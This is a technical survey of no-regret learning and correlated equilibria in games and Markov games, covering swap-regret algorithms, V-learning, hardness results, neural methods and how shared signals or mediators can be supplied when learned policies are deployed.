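For ten actions and a target of 0.05, this means $T\ge\ln 10/(2\times0.05^2)$, or 461 rounds. The rougher bound that Peng and Rubinstein quote, $2\sqrt{T\ln n}$ in total, gives 3,685. Under the first bound, going from ten actions to a thousand only triples the rounds, to 1,382, while halving the target quadruples them. The number of rounds also depends on the payoff scale. In Chicken, where payoffs run from 0 to 7, a gap of 0.05 in the game's own units takes 6,793 rounds even though each driver has only two actions.

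All these round counts assume full feedback, in which the player learns what every action would have earned. A self-play system with a simulator can compute this, but a robot may see only the result of the action it took. Dagan and colleagues note that the number of rounds must then grow at least linearly with the number of actions, rather than logarithmically.

### Rules that keep swap regret low

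Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) introduced regret matching in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. After playing $j$, a player computes, for each alternative $k$, how much more $k$ would have earned in the rounds where they played $j$, averaged over all rounds so far. The player switches to each $k$ for which this number is positive with probability proportional to it, and stays with $j$ with the remaining probability. These numbers are the $G_i(j,k)$ of the CE inequalities, computed on the log so far, so each player pushes down the quantities that must not be positive in a correlated equilibrium. If everyone plays this way, the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

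*A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a later version that needs even less information. Each player knows only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, not even how many other players there are. Every limit point of the joint play is still a correlated equilibrium.

The name "regret matching" also covers a simpler rule, which plays each action in proportion to its positive external regret. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind many poker programs, uses this simpler rule. In a general payoff table the rule leads only to the CCE set, so the phrase "trained with regret matching" doesn't identify which equilibrium set the agents approach.

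Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, found a general recipe that turns any external-regret algorithm into one for swap regret. The player runs $n$ copies of the algorithm, one responsible for each action. In every round, copy $a$ proposes a distribution $q_a$, which amounts to advice on what to play instead of $a$. The player then solves for a strategy $p$ that the advice leaves unchanged:

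$$p(b)=\sum_a p(a)\,q_a(b)\quad\text{for every }b.$$

Such a $p$ always exists, for the same reason that a random walk on finitely many actions has long-run frequencies. The player plays $p$ and gives copy $a$ the round's payoffs multiplied by $p(a)$.

Each copy then does nearly as well as the best fixed substitute for its own action. The copies' payoffs add up to exactly the player's payoff, because following the advice is the same as playing $p$, so the player does nearly as well as the best replacement rule. This takes more rounds, on the order of $n\ln n/\epsilon^2$ instead of $\ln n/\epsilon^2$. With ten actions and $\epsilon=0.05$, that is about 9,200 rounds times a constant factor.

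Blum and Mansour asked whether the factor of $n$ was necessary. Peng and Rubinstein, and independently Dagan and colleagues, answered in 2023 with nearly the same algorithm. Dagan and colleagues' version, TreeSwap, runs external-regret learners at $d$ speeds. The slowest learner updates its strategy $M$ times over the run of $T=M^d$ rounds. The next learner restarts whenever the slowest updates, and updates $M$ times between restarts. This pattern continues down to a learner that updates every round. In each round the player mixes the $d$ current strategies equally.

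To see why this keeps swap regret low, number the speeds from 0 (slowest) to $d-1$. Let $R_i$ be the average payoff of the learners at speed $i$, and let $S_i$ be the average payoff of someone who picks the best fixed action in each of $M^i$ equal blocks of the run. If each learner has external regret of at most $\epsilon$, then $S_i-R_i\le\epsilon$. A learner at speed $i$ holds its strategy constant within each of the $M^{i+1}$ blocks used to define $S_{i+1}$, so no replacement rule can raise its payoff above $S_{i+1}$. The swap regret is therefore at most the average of $S_{i+1}-R_i$ over the $d$ speeds. Each of these differences is the sum of $S_i-R_i$, which is at most $\epsilon$, and $S_{i+1}-S_i$. Over all speeds, the $S_{i+1}-S_i$ terms add up to $S_d-S_0$, which is at most 1 because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so their average is at most $1/d$. The swap regret is therefore at most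 $\epsilon+1/d$.

The number of actions now matters only through its effect on how quickly each learner reaches $\epsilon$. But the number of rounds is exponential in $d$, and $d$ has to grow as the tolerance shrinks. Peng and Rubinstein's count is $(16\ln n/\epsilon^2)^{2/\epsilon}$, which for ten actions and $\epsilon=0.05$ is about $10^{167}$ rounds, so the algorithm is impractical there. Even at a loose tolerance of 0.25, the count is lower than Blum and Mansour's only above roughly $10^{31}$ actions, ignoring the constant in theirs.

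Games with that many actions are common when an "action" is a complete plan for a game with several steps. A player who faces 110 separate yes-or-no decisions has more than $10^{33}$ plans. For such games, both teams gave the first efficient way to compute an approximate correlated equilibrium, at a fixed tolerance, in which a device signals once, at the start of the game.

Fast algorithms of this kind probably cannot achieve better accuracy. Dagan and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, any learner needs either about $n/\epsilon^2$ rounds or a number exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$. The October 2026 hardness theorem of Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues also suggests this, since it concerns very accurate correlated equilibria in games with very large strategy sets.

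For a game with tens of actions, the practical choices are Hedge and a method like Blum and Mansour's or regret matching. The latter methods need more rounds, which is worthwhile if the agents will see their recommendations and can disobey them. Peng and Rubinstein give another reason to use them: a leader that adapts its strategy to exploit a learning follower can manipulate followers that use the common external-regret rules, but not followers with no swap regret.

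### Where the correlation comes from

Learners in self-play randomise independently in every round and receive no signals, so it can seem odd that they reach an equilibrium that needs a correlation device.

The smallest example has two players and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Both get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. In round one both play $a$, and in round two both play $b$. The average joint play puts probability 1/2 on $(a,a)$ and 1/2 on $(b,b)$, so the players never mismatch. Each player's marginal policy plays each action half the time. If the players sample independently from these policies, they mismatch half the time, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

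The round number linked the players' choices. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, describe the shared history of learning agents as the usual source of correlation in machine learning, with the same role as a traffic light on the road. To reproduce the average joint play after training, the agents can draw one shared round number at random and each play the strategy they used in that round, randomising privately. For the 461 rounds of Hedge, the shared draw takes nine bits, and each agent has to store 461 strategies.

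Round 17 of one training run has no particular relation to round 17 of another, so agents from different runs gain nothing by reading the same seed.

A player also learns more from a round number than from a recommended action. For example, if the players in a four-round log of matching pennies show (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, tails) and (tails, heads), neither has any swap regret, because the other player showed heads half the time against each face. But a player who knows which round the device drew also knows the other player's face and can win every time. So the CE guarantee applies when a mediator draws the round in secret and passes each player only its own action, but not when the agents read the seed themselves.

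### The average and the last policy

Teams rarely store every round's strategy. They usually keep the last checkpoint, or train a network to imitate the agent's average behaviour. With the two-round log, the options compare as follows:

| What the two agents run after training | What they share while playing | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Both play their strategies from one randomly drawn round | The draw | 0 |
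| Each plays its own average policy | Nothing | 1/2 |
| Each plays its strategy from the last round | Nothing | 0 |

The last policies look good here because the example ends on a coordinated round. They would still mismatch every time with a partner from a run that ended on $a$. The regret theorems also give no guarantee about the last round.

Garrido-Merchán runs multiplicative weights against itself on rock-paper-scissors, with a step size of 0.1. One agent starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the other with 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25. At equilibrium, both play each move with probability one third. The distance from equilibrium, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over both agents, grows from 0.036 to 1.2 over 2,000 steps, while the first agent's probability of playing rock falls from 0.4 to 0.14. The agents' average policies over time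 still converge to equilibrium. A plot of the current policy's results against its current opponent would be flat, because the two policies rotate together. Measuring how easy the current policy has become to beat would require training a new best response to it.

His other example uses fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. After 20,000 rounds of matching pennies, both players have shown heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium. But each player's current policy always picks one face with certainty, so an opponent who knows it wins every round.

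Boone and Mertikopoulos argue in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability Under Regularized Learning in Games* that no-regret guarantees predict the long-run frequencies of play much better than day-to-day strategies. For the family of algorithms that includes Hedge, the only single points that are stable and attract nearby play are strict Nash equilibria, where each player has exactly one best response, and rock-paper-scissors has none. Low regret doesn't even guarantee sensible actions. They cite an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which the players have negative regret at all times while using only actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the others do.

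Averaging each agent's behaviour separately solves the problem in two-player zero-sum games, because there the marginal policies of a CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Neural fictitious self-play relies on this. It trains a second network to imitate the agent's own past play, and this second network is the one to deploy. In a game like Chicken, the same procedure would produce the marginal policies but lose the correlation between the agents' actions.

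### Neural agents with a mediator's signal

In all of these cases the correlation arises from the history of play. A designer may instead supply a signal during training and hope that the agents learn to use it. Sampat (2026) tested this in a student dissertation, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, published in a series of economics papers by students at Warwick and Monash universities.

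Two neural networks play a new two-action coordination game at every training step. Each receives the payoffs and a private recommendation from a mediator. In the initial experiments, each network minimises the square of its personal regret, Sampat's term for how much more the best fixed action would have earned in the current game against the other network's mixed strategy. This is external regret for a single round, and it is zero for both players exactly when they play a Nash equilibrium.

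Sampat counts a test game as a success if both networks react to the recommendation and each gives the highest probability to the recommended action. The success rate was 0% with a larger representation of the signal, and it stayed at 0% when the network had to multiply the signal into its reading of the payoffs and when it estimated payoffs from sampled actions. The networks ignored the mediator and played the same action with probability 1 whatever it recommended. The success rate reached 43% when Sampat first trained on games in which obeying the mediator gave both players more than any Nash equilibrium, then gradually phased these games out.

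The outcome changed when Sampat replaced the loss with the square of "obedience regret". Obedience regret, which Sampat also calls swap regret, is the most a player could gain by disobeying a recommendation, given how the other network responds to its own recommendation. Sampat trained for 900,000 steps and tested on 100 unseen games at each of 100 checkpoints. The success rate averaged 79% and ranged from 68% to 90%.

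The contrast is large, but it does not show that minimising swap regret makes agents use a signal. Two networks that ignore the mediator and play a Nash equilibrium are in a correlated equilibrium and have no swap regret. In two-action games the CE and CCE conditions coincide, so the stricter condition cannot explain the difference. The difference more likely arises because the new loss explicitly includes the recommended action.

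The loss is also odd because, as Sampat writes the formula, it depends on the recommendation and the other network's behaviour but not on the player's own output. It therefore measures whether obeying would benefit the player, not whether the player obeys. That would explain why the loss was already zero at the first checkpoint, after 9,000 steps, while about a fifth of the test games kept failing.

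As formally defined, the mediator always recommends the one pair of actions with the highest total payoff, which the networks could work out from the payoffs alone. A mediator that switched at random between two good outcomes, as a traffic light does, would test whether the networks can learn joint behavior that independent policies cannot produce.

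## Learning these equilibria in games with states, and running the result

Hedge and its relatives assume that the players face the same payoff table in every round. In a Markov game, an action's payoff also depends on what all the agents do in later steps, so the table at each state keeps changing while they learn. An agent could avoid this by treating each complete policy as one action and running Hedge over the policies. But with ten states, ten steps and five actions, there are $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, deterministic policies, even if we count only those that depend on the current state and step alone. If total payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hedge's bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 after about 32,000 rounds, but the agent would have to keep about $10^{70}$ scores.

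### Policies that share one random draw

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a player's policy as a rule that maps a random sample $\omega$ and the history so far to an action. A device draws $\omega$ once, at the start of the episode. If every player receives the same $\omega$, their policies together form a correlated policy.

Write $V_i^{\pi}$ for player $i$'s expected total payoff when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. The policy is a CCE if, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

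$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}\;\le\;V_i^{\pi}.$$

The sign $\times$ means that the deviating player acts without seeing $\omega$, which the other players still share. Its actions may depend on everything that has happened in the episode. In a CE, the deviating player still receives each recommendation and may replace it with another action, depending on the history.

A player who cannot read the draw can still infer some of it from the others' behaviour. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, give an example with one state and two steps. Player 2 picks one of two actions at random in the first step and repeats it in the second. Player 1 earns 1/2 in the first step if player 2 picked action 1, and 1/2 in the second step for matching player 2's action. Player 1 earns 1/2 on average with any policy that ignores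 the past. If player 1 remembers its first payoff, it can tell what player 2 will do next and earn 3/4 on average.

Anyone who estimates a CCE gap by training a best response should therefore give that response memory, because a memoryless one may miss most of what a real deviating agent could gain.

### V-learning

V-learning is the method that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2021, and later algorithms build on it. Every agent runs it separately and sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, with payoffs between 0 and 1 at each step. For every state $s$ and step $h$, the agent keeps a visit count, an estimate $V_h(s)$ of its total payoff from there on, and a separate no-regret learner that chooses its actions there. The estimates start at their highest possible values, and the learners start by playing all actions equally often. On each visit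 to $s$ at step $h$, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from the learner's current strategy, then observes the payoff $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It raises the visit count to $t$ and updates its estimate to
$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s)+\alpha_t\,\bigl[r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\bigr],\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$
cutting the result off at the highest possible payoff.
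3. It tells the learner that the chosen action cost $\bigl(H-r-V_{h+1}(s')\bigr)/H$, and the learner adjusts its strategy.

The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks as visits accumulate, so rarely visited states keep high estimates, which encourages the agent to explore them. The step size $\alpha_t$ gives recent visits more weight because early updates used poor estimates of the next state's value. With ten steps per episode, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 10%, compared with 1% in a plain average.

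The learner in step 3 is related to Hedge but needs only the outcome of the chosen action. Its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, which matters because the other agents keep changing their behaviour.

Standard Q-learning would store a value for every combination of the agents' actions at each state and step. With ten agents and ten actions each, that is ten billion values per state and step. V-learning stores only one, and the agents do not need to know how many others there are.

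### Running the learned policy

The agents cannot simply deploy their last strategies, since the guarantee covers a policy that they reconstruct from their training history. Each agent therefore saves its strategies and visit counts from all $K$ training episodes. To play a new episode, the agents do the following:

1. Draw an episode number $k$ uniformly from 1 to $K$.
2. In the current state, look up how many times, $t$, training had visited that state at this step before episode $k$.
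3. Draw one of those $t$ visits, using the weights that the value update gave them, and set $k$ to the episode in which that visit happened.
4. Play the strategy that the agent used on that visit, then return to step 2 with the new state and the new $k$.

For example, the agents may start with episode 800, draw a visit from episode 640 for the first action, and then draw one from episode 512 for the second. These repeated draws mirror how the algorithm computed its value estimates. The estimate at a state is a weighted average over past visits, and each visit used the next step's estimate as it stood in that episode. Sampling past visits in the same way gives a policy whose value matches the estimate, apart from the exploration bonus.

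The equilibrium proof also relies on the chain. At each state, the learner's regret is how much more the best single action would have earned than its own play, against the strategies the others used on those same visits. The learner's gain from deviating from one step onwards is therefore at most the average gain from deviating from the next step onwards, plus the regret at this step. Applying this bound backwards from the end of the episode shows that the total gain is at most the sum of the regrets over all steps.

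This works only if the agents draw the same visits. If one agent plays its strategy from episode 512 and another plays its strategy from episode 97, neither faces the opponents its learner trained against. Jin and colleagues therefore give the agents a common random seed at the start of the episode. Because all the agents saw the same states in training, their visit counts agree, and the seed leads them to the same visit at every step. The agents need no further communication, and each still draws its own action privately from the chosen strategy.

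Mao and Başar (2021) independently designed a similar algorithm in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*. They remark that the common seed plays the role of the "trusted coordinator" in the usual description of correlated equilibrium. The match is imperfect because a seed that the agents read, like a round number in a payoff-table game, gives each agent more information than its own action.

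Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because the agents don't need a seed. Jin and colleagues prove that the agents can draw their visits independently and still play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### What V-learning costs

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, V-learning needs $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes to reduce the CCE gap to $\epsilon$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions available to any agent. Replacing each learner with one that keeps swap regret low gives a CE instead, in $H^5SA^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The best earlier bound grew with the product of all the agents' action counts. Any algorithm needs at least $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so V-learning could improve by at most a factor of $H^2$. Mao and Başar's version needs $H$ times as many episodes as V-learning.

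The saved strategies also take up space. For ten agents with ten actions each, a table of joint probabilities has $10^{10}$ entries for each state and step. V-learning instead saves 100 numbers per training episode, ten for each agent, so it takes less space if training lasts fewer than $10^8$ episodes. With ten states and ten steps, the bound on training episodes is about $10^7$, ignoring constants, at a tolerance of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total payoff. At a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is $10^9$, and the saved strategies would take up more space than the table. With twenty agents, the table would need $10^{20}$ entries, and V-learning would take far less space at either tolerance.

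### Faster convergence, and games with more structure

The 2025 algorithm in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* shrinks the CCE gap in proportion to $\log T/T$ after $T$ updates, compared with $(\log T)^5/T for the previous best. A general-purpose learner such as Hedge guarantees only $1/\sqrt{T}$. The new algorithm does better because all the agents run it, so their strategies change gradually and each agent can use its latest regrets to predict the next ones. The algorithm also slows its learning when the regret for every action has become strongly negative.

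The constants in the bound are still large. For the paper's test games, which have two players, two actions and two steps, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.05 only after about 280 million updates. In nine randomly generated games of this kind, the measured gap shrank at the predicted rate.

Each of these updates assumes an oracle that gives an agent the exact expected payoff and next-state probabilities for every action against the others' current strategies, so the updates are not comparable to V-learning's episodes. A team with a full model of its game can compute these values, but a team that learns from played episodes would have to estimate them. As in V-learning, the resulting policy needs a shared random draw at run time.

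In aggregative games, each agent's payoff depends only on the state, its own action and some total of the others' actions, such as electricity demand or traffic load. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) divides the visits to each state into stages. An agent updates its strategy on every visit but its value estimate only at the end of a stage, and the stages become longer when the total fluctuates more. The bound is $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes, the same order as for V-learning in general games, so the extra structure has not yet improved the worst-case bound.

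Huang and colleagues test the method on a two-step fishing game, where each agent's total payoff settles at around 19.2 to 19.5. Those payoffs come from the strategies the agents played while learning. The theorem covers only the policy the agents reconstruct afterwards with a shared seed, so the experiment is encouraging but does not test the guarantee.

In a follow-up, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, each agent also uses the observed total to work out what the actions it did not play would have earned at that step. It still learns about later payoffs only from the action it chose. The extra information tightens the regret bounds when the total is predictable, but the overall order for CCE stays the same. In a simulated smart grid, the learned policies left agents less to gain by deviating than policies from earlier stage-based methods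 did.

### What remains hard

With payoff tables, the agents draw one training round and play their strategies from it. V-learning's reconstruction is much more complicated. Foster and colleagues show that, in general, there is no efficient way to use the simpler procedure in games with states.

Their argument concerns CCEs that consist of a short list of product policies, from which a seed picks one at the start of each episode. Suppose two players play a payoff table whose Nash equilibria are hard to find many times in a row, as one Markov game, and are given a short-list CCE for that game. A deviating player who knows the list can watch the opponent's early moves, soon predict the opponent's strategy nearly as well as if they had seen the draw, and best-respond for the rest of the episode.

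In a CCE, no player can gain from this deviation. So for some list entry, state and step, the two players' strategies must be close to best responses to each other, which makes them an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original table. A computer can find it by checking every list entry at every state and step. An efficient method for finding short-list CCEs would therefore also find Nash equilibria efficiently, which is very unlikely because finding them is PPAD-hard.

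This version of the proof covers policies that depend only on the current state and step. Foster and colleagues extend it to policies with memory in games with three players. They also prove that agents who must learn an unknown game by playing it can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computing power.

If all agents had low regret during training, their training policies would themselves be a short-list CCE. So V-learning's training phase cannot guarantee low regret for every agent, and drawing one training episode at random and replaying it from start to finish is not safe in general. The reconstructed policy avoids this difficulty because its list is enormous. Foster and colleagues calculate that it can mix up to $K^{KHS+1}$ product policies, a number with about 300,000 digits for 1,000 training episodes, ten states and ten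 steps. The agents never write the list down, since the seed generates the entry they need as they play. A deviating player has too little time in one episode to work out which entry is being used.

The problem is no longer hard if the agents can also use shared random bits during training. They can run V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ episodes and replay its output for the rest. With a million episodes, they would learn for 10,000 and replay for 990,000. The learning phase adds at most about $T^{2/3}$ to each agent's total regret. The replayed policy has a gap of order $T^{-1/3}$, so replaying it adds about another $T^{2/3}$. The average regret per episode therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows.

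The same trick works with any method that computes an equilibrium. Foster and colleagues conclude that shared randomness removes the distinction between no-regret learning and equilibrium computation, apart from a small loss in speed, and therefore consider it too strong an assumption for a theory of independent learning. In deployment, a regret bound may depend on a shared seed that the agents need in every episode.

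Another difficult target is a stationary CCE, which uses the same joint distribution over actions whenever the agents are in the same state. This is a natural goal for games without a fixed end, and for a network that takes the current state as input but has no clock or memory. When a game has a last step, we can solve the payoff table at each state of that step, add the resulting values to the payoffs one step earlier, and work back to the start. Without a last step, the right distribution at each state depends on the values of the other states, which depend on the distributions there.

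*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-complete in two-player games where only one player, the controller, influences the next state, even with two actions per player. Earlier work had shown that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, but it used games in which players take turns. In those games, the marginal policies of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty might have come from Nash equilibrium alone. The new result rules this out because CCEs in the games it studies need not reduce to Nash equilibria in this way.

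The proof turns a logic circuit into a game. The second player earns a payoff for matching the controller, and the controller's incentives depend on where each action leads. Any stationary CCE then gives a solution to the circuit. The result holds for a fixed tolerance if no player may gain by deviating, whichever state the game starts in. If this condition applies only on average over starting states, the result for a fixed tolerance depends on an unproven conjecture. Without the conjecture, the result requires higher accuracy.

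The same games become easy if the agents share a seed that lasts for the whole game. Because only the controller affects the states, each player can run an efficient no-regret algorithm over stationary policies, and the seed then determines each player's policy. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers players who switch to another stationary policy but not those who remember earlier moves and infer the seed from them.

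| Form of the CCE | Efficient to find? | What the agents share when playing |
|---|---|---|
| One joint distribution for each state and step | Yes | A new draw at every step |
| V-learning's reconstructed policy | Yes | One seed for the whole episode |
| A short list of product policies | Not in general | One draw from the list per episode |
| One joint distribution for each state, the same at every visit | Not in general | A new draw at every step |

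The hardness results are about worst cases, so training may still succeed on a particular game. All four forms still need a shared signal.

### Which equilibrium training finds

V-learning finds a CCE but does not control which one. Mao and Başar point out that different equilibria of a general-sum game can have different values, so they measure each agent's regret against the equilibrium their algorithm produces.

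Greenwald and Hall's Correlated-Q learning (2003) was an early attempt to control which equilibrium agents play. It estimated each agent's value for every joint action in each state and solved a linear program there for a correlated equilibrium. The program's objective determined which one the agents played, for example the one with the highest total payoff or the one that was best for the worst-off agent. As Mao and Başar note, the method came without a convergence proof, and its tables grow exponentially with the number of agents.

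Marris and colleagues introduced Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles (JPSRO) in the same 2021 paper that proposed choosing the most evenly spread CE. JPSRO treats whole policies as actions in a payoff table. It simulates every combination of the agents' current policies to fill in the table, then computes a CE or CCE of the table with a chosen selection rule. For each agent, it trains a new policy that does as well as possible against the others' play under that equilibrium. It adds these policies to the table and repeats the process until no new policy improves an agent's payoff. The result is a distribution over combinations of policies, so at run time a device has to draw a combination and tell each agent which of its policies to use.

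*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) builds the choice of equilibrium into the training of neural networks. During training, a central network takes all the agents' observations and actions as input. It estimates the value of each joint action and how much each agent would gain by replacing its chosen action with each alternative. Estimating these gains is much faster than replaying the game with every alternative.

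Each agent has its own policy network, which acts on what that agent observes and favours actions with high accumulated regret. Training maximises the agents' total estimated payoff while keeping each agent's regret below a limit. Each limit has a penalty weight that rises when the agent exceeds it. Training starts with an exploration phase without these penalties, because an agent cannot estimate its regret for actions it has hardly tried.

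Lee and colleagues compare the method with standard multi-agent algorithms on small simulated tasks. In a cooperative task, agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding, and in a game of tag, some agents chase others.

| Task | Method | Mean reward | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | Phi-Actor-Critic | −42.2 | 460 |
| | MAPPO | −55.7 | 988 |
| | COMA | −91.2 | 44 |
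| Tag | Phi-Actor-Critic | 12.6 | 482 |
| | MAPPO | 227.7 | 1,085 |

COMA's agents have little regret in the landmark task but get the lowest reward, so low regret alone does not lead to good outcomes. In tag, Phi-Actor-Critic's regret is less than half of MAPPO's and much more evenly spread between agents, but its reward is also about eighteen times lower. Lee and colleagues read MAPPO's uneven regret as a sign that one side dominates the other. Even so, limiting regret seems to greatly reduce reward in this game.

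The hardest test is Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many of those nearby. Phi-Actor-Critic's agents collected 134 apples in total, compared with 117 for MAPPO and 94 for QMIX. MAPPO's agents shared the apples more equally. On an index that combines total reward with equality, Phi-Actor-Critic scored 99.4 and MAPPO 95.5, but MAPPO's standard deviation was 7.6 over five runs, so this difference may be noise.

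These experiments do not establish that the agents reached a correlated equilibrium. In Harvest, the CE gap is computed from the method's own central network, which may be inaccurate for actions that the agents rarely take. The gap also covers only changes to one action at a time, whereas a deviating agent could change its whole policy. A better test would train a new best response against the finished agents.

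Another doubt is whether Phi-Actor-Critic reaches an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Its agents learn to cooperate, which raises their total payoff but is not an equilibrium of a single round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the agents react to past moves and do not know which round is the last. The method may simply produce a higher total payoff at the expense of some stability.

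The policy networks also share no random signal. Given the full state and the accumulated regrets, each agent draws its action independently, so their joint play is a product distribution. A product distribution in which no agent can gain by replacing its actions is a Nash equilibrium of the game at that state. In a single round of Chicken, these agents could learn to play one of the three Nash equilibria but not the traffic-light equilibrium.

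## Supplying the shared signal when the policies are used

A team that wants its agents to coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, must provide a source for that signal wherever the agents run. Ways of providing it differ in whom the players must trust, how many players are needed, and which equilibria can be supported when every player is free to ignore the signal's recommendation.

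| Device | Whom the players must trust | Players needed | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that sends private recommendations | The mediator, to draw fairly and keep secrets | Any number | Every CE |
| Intermediary that acts for players who delegate to it | The intermediary, with control of their actions | Any number | Every CCE, and more if it can punish players who opt out |
| Random seed that all agents read, with a lookup table | Whoever supplies the seed | Any number | Mixtures of Nash equilibria |
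| Public event | Nobody, if nobody controls the event | Any number | Mixtures of Nash equilibria |
| Plain private messages | Nobody, if no players collude | Four or more | Every CE with rational probabilities |
| Encrypted messages | Nobody, if no player can break the encryption | Two | The payoffs of every CE |

### Mediators and intermediaries

For cars, the mediator could be a server at the crossing that tells each car only its own move. If the distribution is a CE, following the recommendations is in each player's interest, so the mediator needs no power over the players, though they must trust it. A player can compare its own recommendations with the agreed frequencies over many rounds, but this check would not reveal that the mediator was leaking those recommendations to someone else.

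An intermediary can also take the actions on the players' behalf. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) models platforms, cartels and AI agents as intermediaries of this kind. If the intermediary cannot react when a player opts out, it can sustain exactly the coarse correlated equilibria. If it can have all the remaining players punish whoever opts out, it can sustain any joint distribution that gives each player at least their security value.

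In Chicken, this extra power to punish a driver who leaves the intermediary is enough to make both drivers always swerve, for a payoff of 6 each. If the intermediary could not punish, a driver who left would go straight while the other still swerved, and would earn 7. An intermediary that can punish would make the other car go straight, so the driver who left would get at most 2. Such an intermediary could also sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

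Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg ask when even a powerful intermediary, which may not mean well, cannot change the outcome. They find that this happens only if the game, after a rescaling of payoffs, has one joint action that gives the highest total payoff and lets each player guarantee their own share of that total by playing their part, whatever the others do. Any other plan lowers the total, so at least one player would do better alone and would refuse to delegate. A regulator worried about pricing agents colluding through a platform could adjust fines or transfers until the market has this property.

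### Why a shared seed is not a private recommendation

A random seed is the easiest correlation device for machine learning teams to install. In Garrido-Merchán's procedure, an integer is drawn from a seed that every policy can read, a lookup table turns the integer into a joint action, and each policy receives its own part. He treats the seed as a mediator, but a policy that can read the seed learns more than its own part, as it also does when it can read a training round number.

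Chicken shows what this costs. Four equally likely seed values are enough to encode the plan with the highest total payoff, 10.5:

| Seed value | Row driver | Column driver | Row driver's gain from doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swerve | Swerve | +1 |
| 1 | Swerve | Swerve | +1 |
| 2 | Swerve | Straight | −2 |
| 3 | Straight | Swerve | −1 |

The gains from going straight on 0, 1 and 2 add up to zero, so a row driver who hears only "swerve" has no reason to disobey.

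A row driver who can read the seed and the table knows when the column driver will swerve, and gains 1 each time by going straight on 0 and 1. This raises the row driver's average payoff from 5.25 to 5.75 and lowers the column driver's to 3.25. If both drivers do this, they crash half the time and average 2.25 each.

The same problem affects any signal that everyone sees in full. Once the players have seen it, nothing else links their choices, so they randomise independently. In equilibrium, each must also be playing a best response, so their play after every value of the signal is a Nash equilibrium. A fully public signal can therefore support only mixtures of Nash equilibria. In Chicken, no such mixture has a total payoff above 9.33, the total at the mixed Nash equilibrium. The ordinary traffic light, which switches between the two equilibria in which one driver goes, has a total of 9.

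The benefit of private signals over public ones depends on the payoffs. Forges and Ray discuss a version of Chicken in which a driver who goes while the other yields gets 17 and the other gets 11. If both yield, each gets 14, and if they crash, each gets 2. A public coin that decides who goes gives each driver 14 on average, and so does a private device that picks each of the three crash-free outcomes a third of the time. No plan can give the two drivers a higher average, because their payoffs total 28 in every outcome without a crash.

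A public event, such as the last digit of the time or a published lottery number, supports the same equilibria as a public seed and requires less trust because nobody has to supply it. Two players can also generate a public coin flip themselves. Each announces heads or tails at the same moment, and the result is whether the announcements match. Neither can bias the result as long as the other chooses at random.

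A seed can deliver private recommendations if the design hides the rest of the table from each agent. Each car could carry a sealed module that reads the seed and outputs only that car's action. Alternatively, a dealer could draw the joint actions for the next thousand crossings and load each car with its own column. The cars then need no connection, but their owners have to trust the dealer, and anyone who copies both columns knows every move in advance.

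For a CCE that is not a CE, the deployment has to supply both privacy and the binding commitment that Moulin and Vial's scheme relies on. A frozen policy that cannot depart from the table provides this commitment. The commitment fails if the policy's owner can override it after seeing the seed, or can retrain it to exploit a fixed seed.

### Teams that share one goal

Secrecy matters much less when all the agents want the same result. Lee and colleagues rely on this in a variant of their distillation method where the agents share part of their noise. Each policy learns to reproduce its own part of the central model's joint action from its local observation, the common noise and its private noise. At run time, every agent recomputes the common noise at each step from a public seed.

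Their smallest test is named after XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two agents each choose −1 or +1, and the team scores 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The recorded data contain (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) equally often. Independent policies that choose each action as often as in the data score 1/2 on average. If both agents see the same bit, agent 1 can play −1 on 0 and +1 on 1 while agent 2 does the opposite, so the team always scores 1.

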